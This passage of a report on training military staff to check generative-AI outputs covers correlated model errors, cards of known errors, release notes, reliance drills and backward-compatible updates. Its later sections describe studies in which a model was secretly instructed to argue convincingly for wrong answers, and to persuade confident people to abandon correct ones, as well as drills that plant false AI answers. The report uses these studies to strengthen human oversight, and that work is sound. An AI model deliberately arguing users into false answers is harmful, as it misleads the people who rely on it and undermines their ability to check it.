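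This routine misses any failure that nobody thinks of, and it doesn't help when the signs of a failure appear too late to act on.

### Why a second judge has to make different mistakes

All four routines check the model against another source: a document, a table, an officer's own calculation, or a report from the road. How much this helps depends partly on how accurate that source is and partly on whether it is wrong in the same places as the model.

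Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the relationship for two judges who each accept or reject a series of claims. Let p1 be the share of false claims that the first judge accepts, p2 the share that the second accepts, and r the correlation between their errors. The chance that both accept the same false claim is:

p1·p2 + r·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

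The first part, p1·p2, is the chance that both judges err if their errors are independent. The second part adds the overlap from shared weaknesses. If r is 0, an error by one judge doesn't make an error by the other more or less likely. If r is 1 and the judges are equally accurate, they err on exactly the same claims.

Suppose each judge accepts 10 per cent of false claims. The formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09r. Out of 1,000 false claims, the first judge accepts 100, and the second exposes those among the 100 that it rejects:

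| Correlation of errors (r) | False claims both accept, out of 1,000 | Share of the first judge's errors that the second exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 28 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45% |
| 0.8 | 82 | 18% |
| 1 | 100 | 0% |

The second judge is equally accurate in every row. When the two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second judge catches half as many of the first judge's errors as it would if their errors were uncorrelated.

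A less accurate judge can therefore be the better check. An officer who accepts 20 per cent of false claims, but whose errors are unrelated to the model's, exposes 80 per cent of the model's errors. A second model that accepts 10 per cent, but whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first model's, exposes 45 per cent. The officer's advantage disappears if the officer reads the draft first and starts to agree with it, because that raises the correlation.

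### Why a second language model is a weak independent estimate

Users of GenAI.mil can now paste one model's answer into another and ask whether it is right. This takes seconds, but the evidence on shared errors suggests that it often provides a poor second opinion.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro subtracted each outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from the model's forecast, then correlated these errors between models. The correlations for the three pairs were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, averaging 0.77. Leaving out 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference. For people in forecasting crowds, Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3, citing Mannes and colleagues (2014).

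This striking contrast rests on a rough comparison. Spiro did not measure the human range on the same questions, and all three models are now old. When an unlikely event happens, all sensible forecasters miss in the same direction, which raises the correlation between any two of them. The errors are also differences in probability, whereas r in the formula describes accepting or rejecting a claim, so 0.77 cannot go directly into the table above.

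More recent work by Fortuna and Bertalanič supports the same conclusion for numerical estimates, which are closer to a fuel figure. They put 529 questions to 15 small open-weight models and found that averaging 30 answers from one model reduced the error of a single answer by a median of only 1.7 per cent. If the errors had been unbiased and independent on each question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 per cent. Asking the same model again is therefore almost useless as a check on its estimates. Different models also tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. When copies of a model debated their answers for three rounds, the spread between the answers shrank by 93 per cent, but their shared error stayed much the same. If an officer has a model argue with itself until it settles on a figure, the agreement will probably not make the figure much more accurate.

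Larger models share mistakes too. On the multiple-choice part of the Colombian law test, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. High confidence doesn't guarantee that a shared answer is right either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a small exploratory comparison on 46 questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude models were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared.

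Choosing a model from another company helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge the same claims, and also trained simple classifiers to judge them from each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, that share rose slightly. The formula explains this, because two judges that are often wrong will often be wrong together even if their errors are unrelated. On three of the datasets, between 8 and 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted in their text answers were false. The figure was below 3 per cent on a set of simple factual statements.

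Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 per cent. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 alone did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so part of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a good reviewer rather than a different one. A second model still finds errors that the first misses, and staff with a spare minute have reason to use one. But the mixed pair missed more than four errors in ten, so its approval shouldn't replace the officer's own estimate.

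People are not fully independent of the models either. Spiro compared forecasting biases across five subjects and found that the models' biases had a correlation of 0.87 with those of human forecasters from before ChatGPT existed. Five subjects are too few to rule out chance, but Spiro plausibly suggests that models pick up people's biases by learning from what people have written. A logistics officer and a model may have learned the same rule of thumb from the same old manual. The brigade's fuel records from its last exercise are a better basis for the fuel estimate because they show what the vehicles used and don't depend on the manual.

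An officer with a good set of routines still has to decide which lines to check when an estimate has 40 and there is time for only ten. The officer can make part of that choice without knowing the model, by starting where an error would matter most, such as the fuel total rather than the format of an annex. When two lines matter equally, the officer would do better to check the one that this model is more likely to get wrong.

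## The case for a lasting routine with a replaceable list of known errors

An officer can use both kinds of knowledge if the training keeps them separate. On this view, a course teaches only habits of checking that work with any model. The current model's known errors go on a list that the officer consults while working. When the model changes, somebody replaces the list and the officer keeps checking in the same way. Soldiers already use radios like this, learning radio procedure once and looking up the call signs and frequencies, which change on a schedule.

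For the invented logistics model that got 100 of 1,000 test questions wrong, the list could be a dated card with three rows:

| Type of question | Wrong answers in testing | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel for movement across country | 36 of 60 | Work out the fuel before reading the draft |
| Precedents from exercises | 25 of 50 | Find the report and read the passage |
| Everything else | 39 of 890 | Check what a decision depends on, and a few other lines at random |

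An officer with 40 lines to review and time to check ten might check the six figures that matter most, two lines that match a known error on the card and two lines picked at random. After a model update, only the two checks that depend on the card have to change.

### Briefing cards

Mozannar and colleagues gave participants such a card before they worked with an AI. The "Human-AI card" described the system's inputs, outputs and training data, the average accuracy of the system and of people, and the system's accuracy on particular groups of cases.

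One of their cards shows how hard it is to choose useful groups. Participants had to decide whether a blurred road image contained a traffic light. According to the card, the AI was right 78 per cent of the time overall, but only 62 per cent of the time on images with one to four traffic lights. To use that figure, a participant would need to know that the image contained a light. The AI's accuracy was 75 to 83 per cent under conditions that people could see more easily, such as daytime or an absence of cars, but this was too close to the average to be much help. Everyone received the card, so the experiments could not measure its effect.

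To write a card, someone has to test the model on the staff's own questions. A vendor can run the model but may not know what a logistics section asks or which fuel rates are correct. The section knows both but has nobody free to mark 1,000 answers. A central team would probably have to do the testing, using questions that units send in.

### Release notes

Officers also need to know when a card has expired, and people are poor at noticing that a model has changed. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) had 252 people match Civil War portraits using face recognition. Each person did eight searches, and the software randomly used an older or a newer model for each. From the second search on, participants judged whether the model was the same as before. They were right 48.87 per cent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed, even though the older model returned 378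 candidates on average and the newer one 20. When the model had stayed the same, they were right only 38 per cent of the time. A card should therefore name the version it covers, and the tool should display the version in use.

Telling users only that the model has changed isn't enough either. In a second study, ten regular users of a photo-identification site learned that a "new model" was available, but not how it differed. They formed conflicting theories about the difference. Some thought the new model was better at matching eyes and ears, while another preferred the old one, believing it took beards, chins and foreheads into account. One thought the old model was slower, though both took the same time.

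Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, suggested that developers could issue an "update card" with each new version of a system, describing changes in its performance, limitations and biases. Hatherley, a philosopher who draws mainly on medical examples, doubts that the cards would help much, because developers often neglect documentation and could hardly keep cards current for a system that changes every other day. The cards would also give users more to read without explaining why the new version reasons differently about a particular case. The lack of explanation matters less for a fuel estimate, because an officer can recalculate a doubtful figure without knowing why the model gets it wrong. The extra reading is a good reason to keep the card short.

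Well-chosen examples can show a change better than a description. In Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat's *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), people corrected a software agent that collected coloured balls on a grid, then decided whether to keep an updated version. One group saw the two versions side by side on the board they had just corrected. Another saw them on the board where the versions' scores differed most. When the update had made the agent worse across a set of 18 boards, the first group chose correctly 42.0 per cent of the time and the second group 72.7 per cent. Yet the two groups were about equally satisfied with what they saw, so officers' opinions of a release note may be a poor guide to its value.

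A release note for the logistics section could likewise show the fuel questions on which the old and new models differ most. To find those questions, testers would have to run both models on the whole test set and know the right answers.

### Cues in the tool's interface

The tool could also display a cue whenever a question fits a known failure pattern, so that officers don't have to remember the pattern or look it up on a card. Somebody would have to build software that recognises the pattern, as well as test the model. Mozannar and colleagues built a dashboard that did this. When a case fell into one of the groups they had found, it showed a description of the group and a recommendation to use or ignore the AI's answer.

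In their question-answering task, the recommendations seem to have hurt participants' performance. Participants who saw GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to multiple-choice questions, without recommendations, got 75.0 per cent right and took about 24 seconds per question. Those who also saw recommendations, but had no lessons on the patterns, got 69.8 per cent right and took about six seconds longer. The evidence is weak, because the p-value after correction for multiple comparisons was 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

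The recommendations did not help with traffic lights either, at least for people who had already taken the lessons. These participants got 79.9 per cent right with recommendations and 82.6 per cent without, and took 7.6 seconds per image instead of 5.9. They pressed the button to use the AI's answer on 66.5 per cent of images with recommendations, compared with 25.5 per cent without.

One possible reason for the poor result on questions is that people who ignored the AI had little else to rely on. On their own, participants got only 52.8 per cent of the questions right, while the AI got 72.9 per cent. By contrast, a logistics officer who sees a cue about cross-country fuel can consult a table of rates. This is an argument for attaching a check to every cue, as on the invented card, but Mozannar and colleagues did not test cues with checks attached.

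Cues may also keep affecting people after they are removed. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested warnings that appeared while people used a chatbot. Afterwards, 27 of 45 participants described being more cautious or less trusting when the warnings were off, though the average rating of overall trust had barely changed. Such caution is useful if it is general, but an officer might also keep following a particular cue after it is removed, which would make the list of known errors harder to replace than it seems.

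Statements about trust can also mislead in the other direction. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) changed a model's explanations but kept its recommendations the same. Among people who knew something about the subject, stated trust shifted, but Wang and Yin found no reliable change in how often they followed the model. To learn whether a cue works, trainers should therefore count what officers check rather than ask how much they trust the tool.

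### Errors that are not on the list

One objection to a list of known errors is that officers may treat it as complete. After dealing with two flagged lines, an officer may feel that the rest of the draft is safe. Something similar happened to the air traffic controllers whom Masalonis trained.

One way to address this is the third row of the card, which lists the error rate for everything else and has officers check some of those lines at random. These checks can also show that the list is no longer good enough. Suppose a section makes 90 random checks a month. At the error rate found in testing, it should find about four errors. The probability of finding ten or more by chance is below one per cent, so if the section finds ten, the model has probably changed or the staff is asking different questions.

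Officers will notice sooner when a cue no longer applies. If the model still got 36 in 60 cross-country fuel figures wrong, five correct figures in a row would occur only about one time in 100. An officer who sees this has good reason to ask for a new test. This assumes that officers make the random checks even in a busy week and recognise errors when they see them.

### Reliance drills

A staff can plant errors to test whether its officers recognise them. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, proposed doing this during ordinary work, much as companies send employees fake scam emails. The organisers either edit the AI's answer by hand or secretly instruct the model to give a convincing false one. Users who report the error pass. Those who accept it get a warning and, if they keep failing, might have to take a course. In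 a medical example, one in every thousand draft emails to patients might contain a planted mistake, and the software could block doctors from sending any emails during the drill.

To learn whether a list is out of date, the organisers could plant some errors from the list and some that the new model has made in testing. If officers catch most of the listed errors but miss most of the new model's, they either need a new list or have one and are not using it. The drill cannot be used to discover the new model's errors, because the organisers have to know them to plant them. It should also include correct drafts, since Hunter and colleagues warn that drills can push people into under-reliance.

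Because false information in a real headquarters could get people killed, Hunter and colleagues confine their military scenario to a training environment. In it, operators review an AI's analysis of possible threats. They suggest long drills, to imitate the sustained attention the job requires. A brigade could hold one during an exercise, though it would be less realistic because officers would know that no real convoy depended on the answer. Drills may make people anxious or lead them to use unmonitored chatbots, so the organisers should explain the purpose afterwards. Hunter and colleagues outline a trial with about 150 medical students but report no results.

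### Testing every new model

Another objection is the amount of testing required. Under the department's 30-day schedule, testers might have to examine a new model about once a month, and GenAI.mil already offers three families of models. Mohanty and colleagues argue that thorough testing becomes impractical and costly as people use models for work the developers did not foresee, and that users therefore hear little or nothing about many updates.

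Testers can reuse their questions, because the correct amount of fuel for a given move doesn't depend on the model. A second test should therefore take less work than the first, especially if a program can mark the answers. The testers would need to keep the questions out of the vendors' training data and add new ones as the staff's work changes.

A late card also does less harm when officers have a routine, because until it arrives they lack only some help in choosing which lines to check.

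### Updates that add few new errors

Vendors could make lists last longer by training new models to avoid negative flips, which are cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Ordinary training does not target negative flips because it does not use the old model's answers. It minimises a loss, a number that grows as the new model's answers get further from the correct ones.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, added a second penalty for new errors. If L is the new model's ordinary loss on a case, the total loss is:

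L + λ·D

D equals L if the old model got the case right and 0 if it got it wrong. The developer chooses λ, which sets the weight of the extra penalty. If λ is 0, training proceeds as usual. If λ is 2, training penalizes the same error three times as heavily on a case the old model got right as on one it got wrong.

Bansal and colleagues tried this on simulated updates to models that predict reoffending, hospital deaths and loan defaults. At first, a heavier penalty made the new model more compatible with the old one and barely reduced its accuracy. Beyond a certain point, further gains in compatibility reduced accuracy noticeably more. They suggest that even partly compatible updates would reduce the effort of retraining users.

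In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to language models. They trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, for each task. The method pulled the model in training towards the old model's prediction when it got the next piece of text wrong, and towards the normally trained new model's prediction when it got it right. When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1 on a language-understanding test, overall accuracy hardly changed, but 10.3 per cent of answers went from right to wrong. The adapter reduced this to 6.1 per cent and raised accuracy by almost seven percentage points, so compatibility need not reduce accuracy.

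Pulling the new model towards the old one worked poorly when the old model was very weak. Phi 1 solved only 3.4 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. Pulling its successor towards it lowered the successor's accuracy by three percentage points and prevented hardly any negative flips.

Echterhoff and colleagues also want a new model to repeat the old one's wrong answers when it cannot answer correctly, because users may have learned to cope with them. This makes some sense for a staff with a list of known errors. If the new model still gets cross-country fuel wrong, officers are better off when it makes the same error as the old one.

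These methods would help US staffs less when the department changes suppliers, because both use the old model's answers to train the new one. OpenAI can do this for successive versions of ChatGPT, but doing so would be harder when ChatGPT replaces Claude. *MUSCLE* doesn't cover updates that change how a model divides text into pieces, as a move to another company's model often would. Hatherley adds that developers can measure compatibility only where they know the right answers, which they usually don't for plans and forecasts. A department that chooses vendors partly by how fast they deliver new models also gives them little reason to spend time making sure a new model still gets right what the old one did.

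Testers can still find and use negative flips without the vendors' help by putting the same questions to the old and new models. Officers are least likely to expect errors on questions the old model answered correctly, so these errors are the first to consider for the new card.

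## Does either kind of training work while the model and the task stay the same?

A card or a routine is worth teaching only if the training helps officers catch errors. In the easiest test, people learn about one system and then use the same system for the kind of work they practised. Training that fails this test is unlikely to succeed when the model or the task changes. Most of the people in the experiments below were students or online volunteers, and none was a staff officer working to a deadline.

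### Lessons on traffic lights

In a 2023 study by Mozannar and colleagues, online volunteers looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from a car. An image-recognition program gave an answer, drew a box around any light it found and displayed a confidence score. Working separately, the volunteers and the program were each right on about 79 per cent of images. If they made mistakes on different images, a good lesson could teach people when to follow the program and when to ignore it.

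The researchers used data from 25 people to prepare lessons on ten groups of images. In each lesson, the learner judged one image with the program's help and immediately found out whether each of their answers was right. The learner then saw a description of the group, such as uncongested highways at night, along with more examples, how often people and the program were right on that group, and advice to use or ignore the program's answer. Learners who got an image wrong saw that lesson again at the end.

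Fifty people who took the lessons got 82.6 per cent of their test images right, compared with 77.2 per cent for fifty who used the program without lessons. The gain is 5.4 percentage points, although the paper's introduction gives it as 5.2. It is unlikely to be due to chance (the corrected p-value was 0.042), but the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 9 points. The trained group also did better than people alone or the program alone, which is uncommon in research on people working with AI.

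Training may have helped partly by making participants less likely to use the program too little. Trained participants pressed the button to use its answer on 25.5 per cent of images, compared with 16.5 per cent for untrained participants. A course for a logistics section should therefore probably cover the questions its model handles well, not only the ones it gets wrong.

The contribution of the descriptions is less clear. Another group practised with immediate feedback but no descriptions, using example images chosen by a different program. This group got 80.4 per cent right, which was not reliably better than no lessons or reliably worse than the full lessons. Some of the gain may have come from trying examples and learning the right answers.

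### The same lessons with a language model

Mozannar and colleagues then taught people about GPT-3.5-turbo, using multiple-choice exam questions from 14 subjects. Participants who took the lessons, which covered seven groups of questions, got 74.4 per cent of the test questions right, compared with 75.0 per cent for those who did not. The two groups also used the model's answer almost equally often, on 40.6 and 40.0 per cent of questions. The results show no sign of a gain, though with groups of this size they do not rule out a real one of about four points.

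The researchers suggest that the model's explanations already gave participants some of what the training taught. Each answer came with a one-sentence explanation, often that the question could not be answered from the information given. Untrained participants could take this as a warning too.

The participants' own weakness at the task, mentioned earlier, probably mattered as well, since they got only 52.8 per cent right alone. The error ratio shows how good they would have needed to be. Let e be the error ratio of a failure pattern and h the person's own chance of being right on questions that fit it. The model is right on 1/(1+e) of those questions, so answering alone pays only when:

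h > 1/(1+e)

If h is 0.528, e has to be above 0.89, which means the model must get at least 47 per cent of such questions wrong. With an error ratio of 0.5, the model is still right two times in three, so a participant who recognised that pattern perfectly and then answered without the model would do worse than if they had never learned it.

For an officer with a table of fuel rates, h might be 0.95. The officer's own figure is then more likely to be right than the model's on any group of questions where the model is wrong more than about 5% of the time. The exam result is therefore weak evidence against teaching error cues to people who know their subject and have their references.

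### Descriptions that miss the pattern

Stringham and colleagues examined the lessons themselves. They knew from the curriculum labels which patterns existed in the models' mathematics errors, and tested whether four automatic methods, including the one from the traffic-light study, could find and describe them. Another language model rated how closely each description matched a known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match).

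One of the simplest methods, giving GPT-4o all the problems the tested model got wrong and asking what they had in common, came closest. It averaged 3.67 on GPT-3.5-turbo's five patterns. The method from the traffic-light study averaged 3.13 on the same patterns, and its best score for any model and subject was 3.25. Having fewer patterns to find did not help, since both methods scored 3.00 on GPT-4o's single pattern.

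A description rated 3 can mislead learners and often leaves out something they need. For errors in abstract algebra, one method produced a description about "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", which fits almost any hard problem.

A staff can partly avoid this difficulty by grouping its test questions under existing labels, such as classes of supply, but it will miss any pattern that doesn't follow those labels. For example, if the model errs whenever an order mentions two units with similar names, the errors will be spread over every class of supply.

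However, poor descriptions cannot fully explain why the exam lessons failed. Stringham and colleagues later taught people the same descriptions Mozannar and colleagues had used, and most of the learners improved on a different measure.

### Predicting when the model will fail

The new measure was whether people could tell in advance when the model was likely to be wrong. For each of 20 exam questions, twenty participants recorded whether they would use GPT-3.5-turbo, would not use it, or were uncertain. They then took lessons on the model's strengths and weaknesses and went through the same questions again.

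Eighteen of the 20 did better the second time. The average improvement was 0.88 standard deviations, a large effect by the usual convention. People without graduate training in computer science gained 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for those who had it. This is mildly encouraging for staffs, where few officers will have such a degree.

The averages conceal some sharp declines, because people applied what they had learned to the wrong questions. Of the 14 subjects, predictions improved on nine, stayed the same on one and worsened on four. The largest changes included these:

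| Subject of the question | Correct predictions before lessons | Correct predictions after lessons |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

One lesson taught that the model did well on questions related to sociology. Participants seem to have counted moral scenarios among these. They came to trust the model too much there, and the number of failures they predicted dropped from 16 to three. Another lesson in the same course taught that the model did badly on mathematical questions. Participants apparently extended this to statistics and machine learning, where their distrust was misplaced.

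A logistics officer could make both mistakes. An officer who learns that the model is reliable on fuel for road marches might also trust its untested travel times for those marches. The officer might also recalculate correct water figures for cross-country moves after learning that the model makes errors on cross-country fuel. The card should therefore state both what each pattern covers and where it ends.

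The study has several weaknesses. It had no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the questions a second time. Scores rose from zero to 63 per cent on questions that fitted none of the taught patterns, but this gain may be largely an artefact, because participants had not yet learned any patterns the first time and could hardly have known that none applied. Stringham and colleagues also recruited doctoral students in language processing and their friends, after a trial with six online workers, only two of whom seemed to understand the task.

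### Telling people to verify

The most direct test of an instruction to check comes from NASA-funded research in the 1990s. Skitka's *Automation* reported several experiments in which students flew a simplified aircraft simulation. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges, and pressed buttons as they passed points on a map. An automated aid announced most events and recommended a response. The students knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

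In an initial experiment with 80 students, those with a mostly reliable aid responded correctly to about 89 events in 100, compared with 84 for those without it. But of the six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, while those without it missed 0.18. A staff that measured only its average accuracy would see the overall improvement but not the increase in errors when the aid failed.

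The next experiment compared three kinds of instruction, with 144 students working alone or in pairs. The first told students that they could verify the aid's recommendations against the instruments, and the second told them that they must. The third explained that people tend to rely too much on such aids, described errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them, and also told students to verify. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" with each recommendation.

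| Instruction | Wrong recommendations followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Students can verify | 3.84 |
| Students must verify | 3.31 |
| Explanation of the errors, plus the order to verify | 2.59 |

The order to verify did not reliably reduce errors of commission by itself, and the prompt on the screen made no difference. The explanation cut these errors by about a third compared with the mildest instruction, but students who had heard it still followed 43 per cent of the wrong recommendations. No instruction changed the number of events that students missed because the aid was silent. A second crew member did not reduce either kind of error.

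These results are discouraging for trainers who hope to rely on telling staff to "always verify". Students skipped the check even though it took only a glance at a gauge on the same screen, which is far less work than finding an after-action report. The explanation that did work described how people misuse automated aids in general and didn't list this aid's faults, so a trainer could use something like it with any model.

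However, the experiment did not fully test verification habits. Students heard an instruction and practised the simulation for five minutes, but they did not drill a checking routine until it became automatic. An officer who has traced figures to their source in 50 practice estimates may behave quite differently from one who has only been told to do so, but Skitka's results do not show whether this is so.

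### Meeting failures in training

Another approach is to let people experience the system's mistakes. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared this with a warning. The participants, 24 engineering students, supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, gave a diagnosis and recommended repairs. The students could check the tanks, gas flows and recent readings themselves, but had to click on each one to see it.

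All the students learned to find faults without the aid in a four-hour session. In a second session they practised with it, after the experimenters warned them that it could fail. The aid worked perfectly during practice for half of the students but failed to raise an alarm for two of ten faults for the other half. The experimenters made sure afterwards that the second group knew about both missed alarms.

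In the 100-minute test that followed, students who had seen the aid miss faults in practice made about 19 clicks a minute to check the system while it appeared to be running normally, compared with 14 for those who had only heard the warning. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 18 per cent of the first group failed to notice it in time, compared with 80 per cent of the second. The difference had almost disappeared by the second missed fault, and it seems the second group had learned from the first one what the other students had learned in practice.

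Experiencing missed alarms in training did not protect students against wrong diagnoses. When the aid misidentified the last fault, 74 per cent of students ordered the wrong repair, and the two groups did about equally badly. Students who had experienced missed alarms were no more careful about checking a diagnosis. By contrast, Bahner and colleagues report that in their earlier experiment, students who met wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not check more often when the aid gave no alarm.

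Staff training would therefore need practice with each kind of error. An officer who has caught invented references in class may get better at checking references but remain just as likely to overlook a missing fuel warning. Practice estimates could cite an invented report, use a wrong fuel rate or fail to mention a shortage, preferably in different drafts so that officers do not learn to expect one of each. These experiments did not test whether the trained students wasted effort on correct advice.

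Checking more helped students catch the wrong diagnosis. On the earlier faults, students who later caught it had looked at 89 per cent of the readings they needed, compared with 49 per cent for those who did not. But about a fifth of the students who made the error had opened every reading that proved the aid wrong and still followed it. A staff officer would make the same mistake by opening the cited report, reading that the road is closed to heavy trucks, and leaving the route in the plan. Trainers should score both whether an officer opens a source and what the officer concludes from it.

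Each group had about a dozen people, so these percentages are rough, and the 18 per cent who missed the first silent fault were two students. The broad finding is still that experience works better than a warning, but only against the failure experienced. This is more useful to an instructor than the general conclusion in the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". If that means that training does not eliminate the problem, the spacecraft and aircraft experiments support it, but they also show that some training reduces the problem.

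### Cadets at West Point

The study whose participants most resemble a military staff is by Kahn and colleagues, who tested 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. Cadets had seven or ten seconds to look at each picture of an aircraft and decide from its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After their first answer, they usually received advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their minds. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all with a university background and aged 25 or younger, who had done the same task in 2022.

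On the easier pictures, where participants could confirm the right answer for themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Those figures include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice performance. The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, so the cadets' advantage doesn't seem to be just suspicion of AI. But the measure is crude because it cannot distinguish people who distrusted the AI from people who were confident in their first answer.

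Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the study's findings in its headline. The study did not randomly assign people to West Point or to any course on AI. The cadets differed from the public before the experiment began: 59 per cent of cadets had studied science or engineering, compared with 36 per cent of the public, and cadets got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right, compared with 52 per cent. The surveys were also three years apart, one before the release of ChatGPT and one after. Any of these differences could have contributed to the results, as could the kind of person who applies to a military academy.

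One of the study's results casts some doubt on education about AI as the reason cadets did better. The researchers scored everyone's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. Among people given wrong advice, this score did not predict who would follow it, and cadets still did better after the researchers controlled for the score. If courses on AI had made the difference, one would expect people with higher scores to make fewer errors, unless the courses taught something the score missed, such as a habit of looking again.

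Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove what caused the difference. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that the results suggest such training "could be effective", and that cadets' training is probably not representative of the wider military. That reading is fair, and the study gives the Army a reason to run a trial in which some officers take a course while others wait for it.

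The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The young people from the public made almost no distinction. Officers like these may well pay attention to test results on a card of known errors. They may also trust a poor card too much, because the cadets responded to the label even though it had no connection with whether the advice was right.

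### A consistently wrong assistant

The aids in these older experiments gave short messages. A language model can also argue for its answer, and *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) shows how much that matters. Psychology students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to argue for a particular answer. It argued for the right answer to all of the first four questions with some students, and for a wrong answer to all four with others.

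On the fifth question, the model always argued against the student's first answer. The table gives the share of students who switched to the model's answer:

| Fifth question | Students learned the right answer after each discussion | Model right four times before | Model wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student was unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student was unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student was confident and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
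| Student was confident and right | No | 38% | 48% |

The first two rows come from separate experiments with 123 and 128 students. These students started with a confidence of little more than 20 per cent, so about 40 per cent might have switched by chance. The last two rows come from a larger experiment with 420 students who were randomly assigned to receive feedback or not. Some of them read a one-line hint instead of having a discussion. In this experiment, the model always argued for a wrong answer, and the students had been 95 per cent confident in the right one.

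Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not make the model any less persuasive, even though the students had been warned. (The 48 per cent in the last row is not reliably higher than the 38 per cent.) In the first experiment, students were told that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically, and the second experiment used the same procedure apart from the feedback. The result agrees with the spacecraft experiment, in which most students who had only heard a warning missed the first silent fault.

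In the experiment without feedback, students with the consistently wrong model rated it as mistaken more often than students with the consistently right model did, but they followed it just as often. An officer can likewise say on a course evaluation that the model makes mistakes and still pass its fuel figure up the chain of command.

Writing down the independent estimate of 45,000 gallons before opening the draft may not be enough. Every student in the study gave an answer and a confidence rating before seeing the model's answer, and many still abandoned a correct answer. But the students relied mostly on intuition and had no rule for handling disagreements, whereas the officer has a calculation that another person can inspect and must review any gap that reaches a set size. The results are good reason to insist on that review, and to do it with the fuel tables instead of asking the model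 to justify its answer.

A comparison within the larger experiment supports that last point. The model's answer was always wrong, yet 42 per cent of students switched to it after a discussion, compared with 17 per cent when they saw only a one-line hint giving that answer. Much of the persuasion therefore came from the model's arguments.

Feedback helped most when the model was inaccurate. Among confident students, the share who switched answers fell to 21 per cent after feedback showed that the model had been wrong four times. But after feedback showed that it had been right four times, 67 per cent were willing to give up a right answer for a wrong one, compared with 38 per cent of those who had no feedback on an equally accurate model. A staff's model will usually be right, so an officer who checks it faithfully could come to trust it too much. This is another reason to plant errors in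 a reliance drill.

The experiment exaggerates the danger in some respects. No staff would keep a model that was wrong every time, and a vendor does not instruct a staff tool to deceive its users. Jones and colleagues also excluded students who consulted outside sources, so the study does not test source checking or recalculation.

Those checks can give officers the feedback that the students lacked. An officer who looks up the cross-country fuel rate learns within minutes that the draft was wrong, and one who compares the estimate with the first day's consumption learns it by nightfall. In class, an instructor can give the right answer after every practice draft, while the officer still remembers why the wrong figure looked convincing. Officers rarely get feedback this quickly on forecasts about the enemy.

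## What a model update does to each kind of training

The people in those experiments practised with the same system they later used. Few US staffs could count on that in 2026, when the department changed the models behind its tools. The damage an outdated list of errors does after such an update depends on how much the errors change and how quickly the list's users notice.

### A game with an update halfway through

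Bansal and colleagues tested this with a web game before they worked on compatible retraining. They hired online workers to play 150 rounds each. In every round, the player saw an object, such as a blue square, and had to label it defective or not defective. An AI named Marvin recommended a label. The player could accept it or press "compute", which always gave the right label. The game then showed what the choice had earned. Accepting a right label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing, to represent the time a person loses by doing the job without help.

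The researchers generated the correct labels at random, so nobody could get better at judging the objects. Players could only learn to recognize when Marvin was wrong. Its errors followed a rule about visible features, such as being wrong about every object that was both blue and square. This rule was a failure pattern with complete coverage, and the players had to work out the error cue from their wins and losses.

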